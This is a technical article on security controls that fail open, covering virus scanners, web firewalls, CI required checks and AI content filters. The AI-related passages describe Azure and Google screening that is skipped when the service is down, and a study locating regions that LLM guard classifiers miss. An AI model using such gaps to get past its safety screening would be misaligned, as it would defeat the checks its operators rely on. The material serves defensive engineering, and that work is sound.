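# Security controls that pass what they do not recognise: fail-open defaults, Goodhart effects and silent gaps

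## What a default verdict is and why it matters

A security control inspects an input or an action and decides whether it may proceed. Examples include virus scanners, web firewalls and the trained classifiers that AI companies use to screen requests to their models and the models' answers. The control's decision is called its verdict, and is normally pass or block.

A security control's default verdict is the one that applies when the control cannot read an input, when the input matches no rule or learned pattern, or when the check did not run. A control will eventually meet such inputs, and the system around it still has to do something with them. Many controls pass them by default and report the result as "clean", "valid" or "safe", the same words they use after a full inspection that found nothing.

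### A gateway and a million messages

A mail gateway is a server that checks messages from the internet before they reach a company's inboxes. Suppose one checks 1,000,000 messages a day (the figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy). Of these, 10,000 are harmful, carrying a malicious program or a link to a fake login page, and the other 990,000 are ordinary mail. The gateway cannot open the attachments on 20,000 of the messages, because they are encrypted or in a format it cannot read, and its administrator has set it to deliver those messages anyway.

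| | Harmful | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9,500 | 990 | 10,490 |
| Read and passed | 100 | 969,410 | 969,510 |
| Not readable, passed by default | 400 | 19,600 | 20,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The gateway passes a message by delivering it and blocks one by keeping it out of the inbox. The 990 ordinary messages it blocks are false positives, and the 500 harmful messages it passes are false negatives. The catch rate is the share of harmful inputs that a control blocks, here 9,500 out of 10,000, or 95%.

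That 95% combines two very different catch rates. The gateway catches 9,500 of the 9,600 harmful messages it can read, about 99%, and none of those it cannot read. Unreadable attachments make up 2% of the traffic but 80% of the misses. Better detection rules would not catch them, so even flawless detection on readable mail would raise the overall catch rate only to 96%. Changing the default from pass to block would raise it to 99%, but would also hold up 19,600 more ordinary messages every day.

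Some controls have another verdict, unknown, for inputs they cannot judge and should leave to a person or a slower scanner. The gateway in the example has no such verdict. Its log shows 989,510 messages passed but does not identify the 20,000 with attachments it never looked inside. A silent gap is a class of inputs that passes unchecked, without an error or an alert that anyone sees. The operator doesn't have the table above, either. They can count blocked messages and will hear from people whose mail went missing, but they cannot get the number of false negatives from the log.

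### When there is nothing to go on

People tend to say "the filter failed" about three situations that have little in common.

Sometimes the control breaks. The scanning process crashes or runs out of memory on an enormous attachment, and the mail server gets an error or no reply instead of a verdict.

Sometimes the control works as designed but does not recognise the input, as with an encrypted attachment or a new kind of fraud that matches no rule. In one common version, a protection mechanism relies on an incomplete list of disallowed inputs. This is entry CWE-184 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of types of software and hardware flaw.

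Sometimes the control never runs. An administrator adds a second mail server and forgets to route it through the gateway, or the scanning service fails to start after an update and mail goes through unscanned.

These failures leave different traces. A crash usually leaves an error somewhere. An unrecognised message may be logged as "passed", just like a good one. A check that never ran leaves no log entry, so someone has to notice that the entry is missing. The failures also need different repairs. For example, restarting a crashed scanner does not help with an attachment that it could not open even when it was working.

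In each of these cases, something still happens to the message. That default verdict may have been chosen beforehand, or it may be an accident of how the code is laid out. MITRE's *CWE-478*, the catalogue's entry on missing default cases, gives a short example of such an accident. A program calls a security check that can return 1 for passed, 0 for failed or −1 for an error, but the code that follows handles only 0 and 1. On 0 the program stops, and on 1 it prints a message and continues. On −1 neither branch applies, so the program continues as if the check had passed, even though nobody wrote a rule to let errors through. The remedy is to add a branch that catches every other value and stops the program.

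Adding a default case only helps if it handles invalid input correctly. Programmers often use it for an option they assume is the likely one, when it should catch invalid input, and MITRE considers this in some cases as bad as having no default case. Another example in MITRE's entry is a mortgage calculator whose code sets the interest rate to 5.00 at the start and then looks up the proper rate for 0, 1 or 2 points. For 7 points it returns 5.00, which looks like an ordinary rate. A gateway has the same flaw if its code starts with the verdict "clean" and changes it only on finding something bad.

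A control is fail-open if it lets inputs through when it fails or cannot judge them, and fail-closed if it blocks them. These labels describe a control's behaviour in one situation better than they describe a whole product. For example, an email gateway might hold all mail while its scanner is down (fail-closed) but deliver every attachment it cannot open (fail-open). If a vendor tells an administrator that its product fails closed, the administrator has probably learned only what happens in a crash.

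"Fail-safe" is more ambiguous, because its meaning depends on which harm the speaker has in mind. A fire door with an electric lock should unlock when the power fails so that people aren't trapped inside, while a bank vault should stay locked to prevent theft. In the computer security literature, "fail-safe" generally means refusing when in doubt, as with the vault.

### The argument for starting from refusal

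The classic case for refusing by default came from Multics, a computer system at MIT on which many people shared one machine and its stored files. *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974) lists five design principles from the project, the first of which is to base protection on permission rather than exclusion. This means that nobody has access until a rule grants it, whereas a mechanism based on exclusion gives everybody access until a rule takes it away.

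Saltzer thought a cautious designer should have to explain why an object is accessible, and that explaining why it should be off limits was the wrong psychological starting point. Size also matters, because people will fail to think properly about some objects in a large system, and the default determines what happens to those.

The rest of Saltzer's argument is about mistakes, and it bears most directly on default verdicts. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to shut out someone who should have access, and the mistake soon comes to light because that person complains. If the mechanism instead works by excluding people, a mistake tends to give someone access they shouldn't have, which Saltzer describes as "a failure which may go unnoticed". That person may not know they have access, or may not want to mention it.

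Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder repeated the argument nearly word for word in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), under the name "fail-safe defaults". It was still used in teaching in 2017, when Levchenko reproduced the page in *Principles*, a university lecture on computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965, but they note that many of the ideas had spread by word of mouth or internal memo, and that where an idea came from another field, they named the person who first saw that it applied to computers.

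The 1975 version also adds that the failure may go unnoticed "in normal use". Saltzer and Schroeder explain why on the same page, where they argue that protection mechanisms should be small and simple. Normal use doesn't usually include attempts to get at things one shouldn't. People doing their jobs constantly test the permissions without meaning to, but they hardly ever test the exclusions.

An exception to Multics's own access rule illustrates the asymmetry. Every file had a list of who could use it, and anyone who matched no entry was denied access. But a file's owner could also let a whole project read and write the file, then add a more specific entry to exclude one member. In a footnote, Saltzer concedes that this violates the principle "because of the risk of undetected errors", but defends it as less clumsy than listing every other member by name.

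If the owner misspells Jones's name in an entry granting access, Jones cannot open the file and soon reports the problem. If the owner misspells Smith's name in an entry denying access, Smith still matches the entry that gives the whole project access and can keep reading and writing the file. Multics would not have warned the owner. An early version checked new entries for nonexistent people, but the designers removed the check because the presence or absence of an error message revealed who had an account.

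The argument has limits. Neither paper counts errors, and both say only that mistakes "tend" to go one way or the other. The claim that people quickly detect a wrongful refusal also assumes that somebody is waiting for what was refused. A supplier will chase a missing invoice, but a mail gateway can block a new customer's first enquiry without anyone at the company noticing. Mail also differs from Multics, where an owner could list the permitted users in advance, because a gateway has to accept messages from strangers. No company can list everything it is willing to receive, so it can't rely on a pure permission list, and the default decides more cases.

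Still, the asymmetry largely applies to the gateway. Each of its 990 false positives gives a sender and a recipient some reason to complain, while the senders of the 500 false negatives have good reason to keep quiet.

Saltzer and Schroeder's next principle, complete mediation, addresses skipped checks. It requires the system to check every access to every object, including during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They also advise scepticism about any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. For example, a gateway might deliver today's message unchecked because yesterday's message from the same sender was clean.

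### Where the weakness sits in today's catalogues

MITRE now catalogues the problem as *CWE-636*, "Not Failing Securely". The entry covers products that respond to an error or failure by falling back to "a state that is less secure than other options". In October 2026, release 5.0 of the catalogue removed from the title the words "Failing Open", which are now listed as an alternate term. The entry still cites the 1975 paper.

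The CWE-636 entry traces the weakness to a wish to "fail functional", which means keeping a product running when something goes wrong, to save on administration and support. Its main example is a network switch, which normally sends traffic only to the intended machine. When the table it uses to direct traffic overflows, the switch may send everything to every machine instead. The network stays up and users notice nothing, but an eavesdropper can now receive traffic meant for others. MITRE says that, at the least, this sort of fallback gives administrators a false sense of security. A narrower entry under CWE-636 covers programs that keep running after they fail to start up properly, which is one way a check can end up never running.

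The catalogue lists the prevalence of failing open as undetermined. According to a 2008 note, there were few public examples because design flaws are hard to fix and people rarely report them. A low count in the vulnerability databases is therefore weak evidence that failing open is rare.

Failing open has recently become a more prominent concern. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks to web applications, which many developers use as a starting checklist. The current edition, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), added "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" (A10:2025) in tenth place. This category groups 24 weakness types around improper error handling, logical errors and failing open.

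Contributors supplied data on more than 2.8 million applications for that edition. OWASP acknowledges that such data mostly reflects what the industry can test for automatically, and that it may take years before anyone can test for a given weakness at scale. It therefore fills only eight of the ten places from the data and the other two from a survey of practitioners.

The number 24 needs some care because the members, all named in MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025*, cover different problems. CWE-636, CWE-478, return values that a program never checks, and errors that it detects but ignores can all produce an accidental pass. The list also includes division by zero and three entries on sensitive information that leaks through error messages or debugging code, which is a different problem. MITRE took the list directly from OWASP's mappings and plans to work with OWASP on improving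 them, partly because some of the members are very general.

The 24 weaknesses listed under A10 do not include CWE-184, which covers incomplete lists of disallowed inputs. The omission makes sense, because a message that matches nothing on a list causes no error. CWE-636 also excludes this case, because it covers only what happens after an error or failure. A development team could address everything in A10, make every crash and timeout fail closed, and still have a gateway that delivers any message its rules do not cover.

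## How rule-based controls pass what they did not check

A rule-based control compares an input with a list written in advance, such as signatures of known viruses or patterns that occur in attacks on websites. If nothing on the list matches, the control passes the input. The lack of a match is good evidence that the input is harmless only if the comparison runs, the list has entries, and the control reads the whole input in the same way as the program that will receive it. When one of these conditions fails, there is still no match, and many controls report a pass.

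Some of the examples below are bugs, but most are behaviours that the vendor documents, often with a reason and sometimes with a setting to change them. Administrators who never read that documentation are left with the vendor's default.

### Files over the size limit

Virus scanners limit the work they do on any one file because a small archive can unpack into an enormous amount of data, and reading it all could tie up a mail server. ClamAV, a free scanner that many mail servers run, has default limits of 100 MB for a single file, 400 MB of data per scan, 17 levels of nested archives, 10,000 files in one container and two minutes of scanning. These defaults are listed in *clamd.conf*, the manual page for its configuration file. According to the manual, setting some of these limits too high may severely damage the system.

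ClamAV does not scan a file over the size limit, but by default it still reports the file as "OK". Open Build Service's *clamav-document-maxsize.patch* adds a warning about this to the scanner's manual for openSUSE, a version of Linux. The warning explains that scanning stops at the limit and the file gets the same "OK" as any other, though the limits it quotes are older and lower than today's. ClamAV doesn't log clean files by default, so an oversized file normally leaves no line in the log.

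The AlertExceedsMax setting, which is off by default, changes this. When it is on, ClamAV reports a file that is too big as a virus, under a name beginning "Heuristics.Limits.Exceeded". The openSUSE note says that such a finding does not imply infection and that any software acting on the results should be able to handle it.

A ClamAV user who hit a scan limit in December 2025 got a summary reading "Infected files: 1". The alert named the data limit, although he believed he had hit the time limit. In the mailing-list thread *A MAJOR problem with "remote" scanning using ClamAV*, Snyder, who works on ClamAV at Cisco, suspected that the user was right. Snyder explained that the scanner can note that one file in an archive would exceed the data limit, carry on with the smaller ones, and then run out of time, but that it reports only one of the two alerts. ClamAV reports a file as either clean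 or infected, so an administrator has to decide which result an unscanned file should get.

In *local virus scanning with clamav*, developers at GOV.UK, the British government's website, give instructions for turning on the alert and raising the limits to 500 MB per file, 2,000 MB per scan and 35,000 files. For one troublesome document, they kept adjusting the maximum number of files until the scan stopped reporting that it had reached the limit. Without the alert, the scan would have returned "OK" from the start, and they would have had no sign that the limit needed adjusting.

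The gateway in the earlier example, which delivered attachments it could not open, could easily be running ClamAV. ClamAV's AlertEncrypted setting, which makes the scanner report encrypted archives and documents, is also off by default.

File storage has the same problem on a larger scale. ONTAP, the software on NetApp's network storage systems, can send a file to a separate virus-scanning server before a user opens it. If no scanning server is available, users can open the file anyway unless an administrator has turned on an option called scan-mandatory. Even with that option on, according to NetApp's *Create ONTAP Vscan on-access policies*, files above a maximum size are exempt from scanning, as are files whose folder or extension is on the administrator's exclusion list. The maximum is 2 GB by default, but an administrator can lower it, for example to 1 MB. NetApp's support article *Can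 the file support bypassing virus scan if the maximum file size is exceeded?* confirms that users can open files over the maximum without a scan, whatever the value of scan-mandatory.

So the "mandatory" setting covers only one of the two kinds of failure, a missing scanner. Calling a whole product fail-closed has the same problem, because the product may fail closed for some kinds of failure but not others.

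NetApp exempts files above a size limit because scanning large files delays the users waiting for them. NetApp's *vscan timeouts occur when max-file-size is set too high* warns that the scanner may not finish such files in time, which can leave users unable to open them. Raising the limit can therefore block files that would otherwise have passed unscanned without anyone noticing.

Oracle's ZFS storage appliance also has a maximum file size for virus scanning, 1 GB by default, but a separate switch controls whether users may open larger files. Oracle's *Virus Scan Properties and Logs* (2019) justifies leaving large files unscanned because they are probably things like databases, which are unlikely to be executable themselves and so pose less risk. The switch is on by default, so this appliance also lets unscanned files through. But here a stricter site can turn the switch off and raise the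 maximum, and then know that a scanner has read every file its users can open.

### Requests read only at the beginning

The scanner skips an oversized file entirely. A control can also check only the first part of an input, find nothing wrong there, and pass the whole input.

AWS WAF, Amazon's web application firewall for its cloud services, can by default pass parts of a request that it has not checked. A web application firewall reads requests on their way to a website and blocks those that match known attack patterns. The body of a request holds what the visitor sends, such as a filled-in form or an uploaded photo. For some Amazon services, AWS WAF can inspect only the first 8 KB of the body, about three pages of plain text. For others, the limit is 16 KB. Customers can raise that limit to 64 KB, which costs extra according to AWS's *Body*, the reference page for this part of a rule.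 AWS WAF also limits its inspection of headers, the lines of technical information that precede the body. If a request has 205 headers, the firewall inspects only 200.

On AWS, the service in front of the firewall sends it only the beginning of a long request. If the firewall allows the request, AWS forwards all of it to the website, including the part the firewall did not inspect.

Each rule that reads the body has a setting for oversized requests, with three values. "Continue" applies the rule to the part that is available. "Match" treats the request as matching the rule without looking at it, and "No match" treats it as not matching. The safe value depends on what the rule does with a match:

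| Setting for an oversized request | Rule that blocks what it matches | Rule that allows what it matches, where the firewall blocks everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Blocks only if the first part matches | Allows the whole request if the first part matches |
| Match | Blocks | Allows without inspection |
| No match | Leaves the request to the remaining rules | Leaves the request to the remaining rules, and blocks it if none allows it |

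"Match" is fail-closed in one column and fail-open in the other. Anyone who writes a rule in AWS's web console has to pick one of the three values, but many companies configure their firewalls with scripts, where the default is "Continue".

"Continue", which is probably what most people would guess the firewall does, catches attacks near the start of a request, but a request that passes under it looks just like a fully inspected one. AWS notes that the firewall cannot detect attack patterns beyond the limit and doesn't log the contents of request bodies, so the administrator cannot use the log to check what was in the rest. AWS advises blocking every oversized request and then writing exceptions for the legitimate ones, such as those sent to a customer upload page. The firewall still doesn't inspect these exceptions past the limit, but the administrator has chosen which requests to exempt.

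In December 2025, Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of many websites, tried raising the limit on how much of each request its firewall reads. It did so after the discovery of a serious flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building web pages. Requests to React sites can by default be as large as 1 MB, but the firewall read at most 128 KB on Cloudflare's Enterprise plan and less on others. Cloudflare's *Increased WAF payload limit for all plans* (2025) announced that the firewall would read 1 MB for all customers.

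Cloudflare soon restored lower limits. *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025) attributes the decision to a surge in false positives, as rules that had worked well on the first few kilobytes of a request began to match harmless material further in. The firewall now reads up to 1 MB of each request on the free plan, 8 KB on the Professional and Business plans, and 128 KB on Enterprise. Moving from the free plan to Professional or Business therefore cuts the limit to less than a hundredth of what it was.

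### Checks that did not run

Software projects often use automated checks, such as security scans, to decide whether a change may go into the main version of their code. GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, lets a project mark some of these checks as required, and a change cannot go in until they succeed.

A check on GitHub usually corresponds to a job, a series of steps that GitHub runs on one of its machines. Developers can attach a condition to a job, such as running it only on certain branches. If the condition is false, GitHub skips the job and reports its status as "Success". According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a proposed change can then be merged even if the check was required.

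Counting a skipped job as passed is defensible when the project's own condition excludes the job from some kinds of change. The project has presumably decided that those changes don't need the job, and blocking them all would be a nuisance. It is less defensible when GitHub skips a job because another job it depends on has failed. Suppose a project has a security scan and a job named "ready to merge" that depends on it, and has marked only the second as required. If the scan finds a flaw and fails, GitHub skips "ready to merge", and the change may still be merged.

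The remedy in GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* is to add the condition always() to the required job, so that it runs even after an earlier failure. The job must then check the scan's result itself. According to the same page, if GitHub skips a whole workflow (a set of jobs) rather than a single job, for instance because the change touched only files that the workflow ignores, the workflow's checks stay "Pending" and block the change. Whether a skipped check on GitHub fails open or closed therefore depends on whether the condition that skipped it applies to the job or to the whole workflow.

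In 2025 CircleCI, a company that runs such checks for other people's projects, announced in *Skipped Status Will Now Return Success* that from April 28 it planned to report skipped jobs as successes instead of failures, to match GitHub's definition. The change would have applied to jobs skipped by a condition that somebody had written on purpose, but also to jobs skipped because an earlier required job had failed or because the configuration asked for too many parallel copies.

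User feedback led CircleCI to postpone the change. It then dropped the idea and decided to report nothing for a skipped job. Under GitHub's rules, a required check with no report blocks the code change until a report arrives. CircleCI's *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* states that the purpose is to prevent "situations where required checks could be bypassed when jobs are skipped". This second notice describes the old status as "pending", while the first described failures, so the original behaviour is somewhat unclear. The new behaviour is now live, according to CircleCI's *GitHub App Integration*, and matches what CircleCI already did for customers who connect to GitHub by an older method.

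GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, has also changed its policy on skipped checks. It once accepted changes whose checks it had skipped, then stopped, and then added a setting that lets projects accept them again, as GitLab's *Add setting to allow merge on skipped pipeline* records. Today, if a project requires its checks to succeed, a skipped pipeline (GitLab's name for a set of checks) blocks the change unless the project has chosen otherwise. GitLab's *Auto-merge* describes the requirement as "the existence of a successful pipeline, not the absence of failed pipelines". A project imported from elsewhere can still meet this requirement with its old results, which are imported with it, even though no checks have run in the new location.

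All of these services handle cases where the system deliberately left out a check. A check can also fail to run because the service that performs it is down, and two large AI providers let requests through when that happens.

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its business customers and screens both the questions and the answers for hateful, sexual or violent content and for self-harm. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering. The customer's application receives the model's answer with HTTP status 200, the web's standard code for success. The response also includes an object named content_filter_results, which contains an error with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this error but lets them decide what to do next, and an application without this check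 will show the answer to the user. Although the filter consists of trained classifiers, their training does not cause this failure, since none of them has returned a judgement.

A user on Microsoft's community forum posted a response in which the error was in an object named content_filter_result, without the final "s" of the documented name. The documented object was also present but empty, and the response ended with the normal reason, "stop". Even code that checked for the error would have missed it if it looked only in the documented object. One post doesn't show how often this mismatch occurs.

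Google's equivalent is Model Armor, a service that can screen requests to its Gemini models and the models' replies. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips the screening and continues processing the request if Model Armor is not available in the region, is temporarily unreachable, or has an internal error. Google acknowledges that this can expose unscreened prompts and responses, and says it designed the integration for high availability. However, if Model Armor is available in a region but the customer's screening template is missing there, the request fails with an error.

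The integration also does not screen uploaded documents such as PDFs, so a customer who wants them screened has to call Model Armor separately. The command that turns on protection for a whole project starts it in a mode that inspects requests but does not block them.

### An empty list of rules

If a scanner has no patterns, "none of the patterns matched" is true of every file. Logicians call this vacuous truth, and programming languages follow the same convention by returning false when code checks whether any item in an empty list meets a condition. The convention is sensible in general but dangerous in a security control, because a control that has lost all its rules will finish without an error and find nothing.

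In *When a Commit Guard Cannot Run, It Must Block*, an article revised in September 2026, a software developer describes a guard that ran on their machine. Each time they saved a change to a project's history with the program Git, the guard searched the change for passwords and confidential names. Git cancels the save if the guard ends with any exit code other than zero, the usual signal that a program has succeeded.

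The guard consisted of several programs in a chain. A small script called a Python program to fetch the list of patterns, and that program needed an add-on library called PyYAML. When the library was missing, the Python program printed an error message and stopped without producing any patterns. The script ignored the failure and treated the empty output as an empty list of patterns. With no patterns to search for, it found no matches and ended with exit code zero, so Git saved the change.

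The error message was on the screen, but nobody noticed it at the time. The fault was also intermittent. The machine had three copies of Python, and the one in everyday use had the library. Only sessions that used another copy ran without protection, so a developer who tested the guard would usually have found it working.

The repaired script checks three things before it searches: that the Python program ended successfully, that its output finishes with an agreed marker, and that the list contains at least one pattern. These checks catch different faults. For instance, a program can report success after printing only half its output, or print an empty list with the correct marker. The developer also rewrote the Python program so that it no longer needed the library.

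The guard also had a list of permitted exceptions, and used the standard search tool grep to remove them from its findings. Grep normally returns 0 if it selects some lines, 1 if it selects none and 2 if an error occurs. Here, a 1 was a good result, because it meant that every finding was a permitted exception. To keep a 1 from stopping the script, somebody had added an instruction that turned any failure into success, including a 2. A typing error in the list of exceptions would therefore make grep fail and output nothing, and the guard would discard all its findings even though its rules had loaded and matched.

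An out-of-date list has the same effect as an empty one on anything newer than the list. ClamAV's FailIfCvdOlderThan option returns an error if the virus database is more than a given number of days old. The default is −1, which disables the check.

### A wrong description of the input

In the cases so far, the control left something out. A control can also run properly and apply a full set of rules to the entire input, yet still pass something harmful because its description of the input is wrong.

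CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs on customers' computers and watches for signs of an attack. The company often sends it new detection rules as data files, which do not change the program itself. Before a file goes out, a control called the Content Validator checks it against a definition of the fields each type of rule may use. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how a bad file passed this check.

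In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule to detect attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The rule type was defined with 21 fields, but the code in Falcon that supplied their values provided only 20. This made no difference for months because every rule of the type had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches any value, so Falcon never needed to read that value. All 12 automated test cases also had a wildcard there.

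On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which checked for a specific value in the 21st field. The Content Validator compared them with the definition, which allowed a 21st field, and passed them. Falcon then tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed. Because part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million machines were affected.

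The validator checked the file against a document when it should have checked it against the program. It detected no failure, so neither changing its settings nor making it fail closed would have helped. Most of CrowdStrike's repairs address this mismatch. Its build tools now compare the number of fields in the definition with the number that the code supplies, and its procedures require a test of every new rule before release, where previously one rule was tested to represent the rest. Falcon also now has a check that stops it from reading past the end of the list, which matters because it works even if the validator is wrong.

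The crash was an accident, but the same kind of mismatch occurs between firewalls and the websites behind them, and attackers can look for it. Both have to parse each request, which means splitting it into parts and working out which text is the value of which field. If they identify different starting points for a field, the firewall may inspect different text from what the website acts on.

In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They took simple attacks that all five firewalls in the study had blocked in preliminary tests. They kept the attack text unchanged but automatically made small changes to the structure around it, then sent the resulting 373,670 requests through the firewalls to small applications built with seven popular web frameworks. They counted a request as a bypass only if it got past the firewall and the application then read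 the attack text correctly.

After removing duplicates and changes that made no difference, Akhavani and colleagues had 1,207 distinct bypasses. Of these, 557 involved JSON, 351 multipart forms and 299 XML, which are three common formats for sending data to a website. All seven frameworks were open to at least one bypass. The results are less clear for the firewalls, because the abstract attributes the bypasses to all five but the detailed list marks AWS WAF as not bypassed. The total counts the different ways through each pair of firewall and framework, which the study went looking for, so it is not a failure rate and gives little indication of how much harmful traffic gets past a firewall on an ordinary day.

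Most of the firewalls passed malformed requests by default because they could not parse them. The study left out of its total the requests that no web framework could read either, which is reasonable because an attack that the website cannot read does little harm. If it had counted every request that got past a firewall, more than half of all the altered requests might have qualified. Much of the protection therefore came from the websites' own strict parsing.

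All five firewalls ran with their default settings. Akhavani and colleagues argue that different detection rules would have changed little, because the firewalls parse requests incorrectly before applying the rules. Their remedy is a separate program that checks each request strictly against the published standards and either rewrites it into a standard form or rejects it. In their tests, this program stopped every bypass they had found.

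### The same return value for two different results

A few lines of code can illustrate most of these failures. The pseudocode below shows a generic rule-based control function and the part of the system that calls it.

```
function check(input):
    rules = load_rules()           # gives an empty list if loading fails
    text  = read(input, LIMIT)     # gives the first part, or nothing at all
    for each rule in rules:
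        if rule matches text:
            return BLOCK
    return PASS

verdict = check(input)
if verdict is not BLOCK:
    let the input through
```

The last line of the function returns PASS if all the rules ran on the whole input and none matched. It also returns PASS if there were no rules, if the text was empty because the control could not read the input, or if the harmful part came after the limit. If the function crashes or takes too long, it returns no verdict, and the caller lets the input through because it stops only inputs marked BLOCK.

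In the corrected version, PASS has to be earned:

```
function check(input):
    rules = load_rules()
    if loading failed or rules is empty:
        return UNKNOWN, "no rules"

    text = read(input, LIMIT)
    if reading failed:
        return UNKNOWN, "could not read the input"

    problem = none
    for each rule in rules:
        result = compare(rule, text)
        if result is MATCH:
            return BLOCK
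        if result is ERROR:
            problem = "a rule did not run"
    if input is longer than LIMIT:
        problem = "read only in part"

    if problem is not none:
        return UNKNOWN, problem
    return PASS

verdict = check(input)
if verdict is PASS:
    let the input through
else:
    stop the input and record the reason
```

The function still blocks an oversized input if it finds a match in the part it could read. The caller now lets an input through only if the verdict is PASS, so a crash, a timeout or a misspelt verdict also stops it. Stopping the input is the simplest way to handle UNKNOWN, but there are others.

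CrowdStrike's file would have passed this version too, because the rules loaded, the validator read the whole file, and every comparison ran. Catching that kind of error requires testing the input on the program that will receive it, or on an exact copy.

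## Why trained classifiers give unfamiliar inputs a confident label

A rule-based control can find that an input matches none of its rules, even if the code then reports that as a pass, but a trained classifier has no equivalent result. Its developers train it on examples that people have labelled, such as clean and malicious messages, until it can tell them apart. It then computes a score for any input it can read, and the verdict depends on which side of a threshold the score falls.

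A classifier with two labels assigns one of them to every possible input, including inputs that resemble nothing in its training data. A filter trained on English office mail will also label a message in Welsh, a page of random characters or a fraud invented last week. Its developers probably never chose a label for any of these. The default verdict depends on details of the method and the training data, and an administrator cannot look it up in a manual, as they can with ClamAV's file size limit.

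### Words missing from the training data

Naive Bayes is an old method for filtering mail, and simple enough to work through by hand. The filter counts how often each word occurs in the clean and the malicious training messages. For a new message, it starts from the odds that any message is malicious and multiplies them by one fraction per word:

```
odds of malice = P(malicious) / P(clean)
                 × P(word 1 | malicious) / P(word 1 | clean)
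                 × P(word 2 | malicious) / P(word 2 | clean)
                 × ...
```

P(word 1 | malicious) is the fraction of words in the malicious training messages that are word 1. The method is "naive" because it treats the words as independent of each other once the label is known.

Suppose that 1% of mail is malicious, as at the gateway in the earlier example, and that the filter blocks any message with a probability of malice above 50%. The starting odds of malice are 1 to 99. A message then arrives made up entirely of words missing from the training data. Each word has a count of zero under both labels, so each fraction is 0 divided by 0, and the programmer has to handle that case.

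The simplest way is to skip unknown words. That leaves nothing to multiply, so the odds stay at 1 to 99 and the message passes with a score of 1%, whether it has one unknown word or a thousand. The 1% is just the share of all mail that is malicious, but in a log it looks like the result of an analysis.

A standard alternative is add-one smoothing, which adds 1 to every word's count under each label so that no count is zero. Suppose the clean training messages contain 1,000,000 words, the malicious ones contain 10,000, and the filter has a vocabulary of 50,000 words. Smoothing adds 50,000 to both totals. An unknown word then has a probability of 1 in 1,050,000 in clean mail and 1 in 60,000 in malicious mail, so it multiplies the odds of malice by 1,050,000 / 60,000 = 17.5. With one unknown word, the odds are 17.5 to 99, a probability of 15%, and the message passes. With two, they are about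 306 to 99, a probability of 76%, and the filter blocks it.

The factor of 17.5 comes from the amounts of training text, not from what the words mean. A word is more likely to be missing from a small sample than from a large one. If a company trained its filter on a big public collection of malicious mail and a little of its own clean mail, the two totals might be reversed, and each unknown word would divide the odds by 17.5.

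| Unknown words | Skipped | Smoothed, with 1,000,000 clean and 10,000 malicious training words | Smoothed, with 10,000 clean and 1,000,000 malicious training words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 15% | 0.06% |
| 2 | 1% | 76% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 1% | 98% | 0.0002% |

A programmer might also forget the problem and leave 0 divided by 0 in the code. In many programming languages the result is a special value called "not a number", and any test of whether it is above or below a threshold is false. A filter that blocks scores above 50% would then pass the message, while one that passes only scores below 50% would block it.

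Most real messages contain some familiar words, which can outweigh the unfamiliar ones. In the smoothed filter with more clean training text, a word that occurs 1,000 times in the clean messages and never in the malicious ones divides the odds that a message is malicious by about 57, enough to offset one unknown word but not two.

The calculation contains a sign that the message is unfamiliar. Two unknown words in a row have a probability of about 1 in a trillion under the clean label and 1 in 3.6 billion under the malicious one, both far lower than for two common words. But the filter loses this information when it divides one probability by the other, because two much larger probabilities could give the same ratio.

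### An input with no known features

Logistic regression, another common method, adds up evidence instead of multiplying it. Each feature of a message, such as a word, has a weight. The classifier adds the weights of the features that are present to a constant, b, and converts the sum into a probability with the sigmoid function:

```
score = sigmoid(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + ... + b)
sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
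```

Each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. A message with no known features has only zeros, so its score is sigmoid(b). If b is ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6, the score is 1% and the message passes, as it does in the naive Bayes filter that skips unknown words.

Training adjusts b along with the weights, so b need not exactly match the share of malicious mail. It also depends on how developers assemble the training data. They often use equal numbers of clean and malicious messages, because the rarer label would otherwise have little influence, and b may then end up close to 0. If b is exactly 0, the score is 50%, and the verdict depends on whether the programmer wrote "above 50%" or "50% or above".

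Some guard models, the classifiers that screen an AI system's inputs and outputs, use the same formula as their last step. Here the x's are hundreds or thousands of numbers that a language model computes from the text. They are almost never all zero, so the default is no longer sigmoid(b). The score for an unfamiliar text depends on whatever numbers the language model produces for it.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, looked for gaps in this last step. They trained three guards, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, to detect toxic text, and collected the guards' internal numbers for 10,000 toxic statements. They drew boxes around these numbers, treated the boxes as the harmful region, and calculated the lowest score in each box. The exact calculation is easy because the score only rises or only falls as any one number grows, so the lowest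 score is always at a corner. For all three guards, every arrangement of boxes they tried contained points that the guard would label as harmless.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a corner combines the most favourable value of every number at once and, in a box with hundreds of dimensions, can be far from any real example. Kezins and colleagues also could not turn such a point back into text, so they did not show that any real message would reach it. When they described the harmful region with bell-shaped clusters, which put much less weight on the corners, they estimated that the guards covered 90% of it with GPT-2, 80% with Llama and 55% with BERT.

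### Neural networks far from the training data

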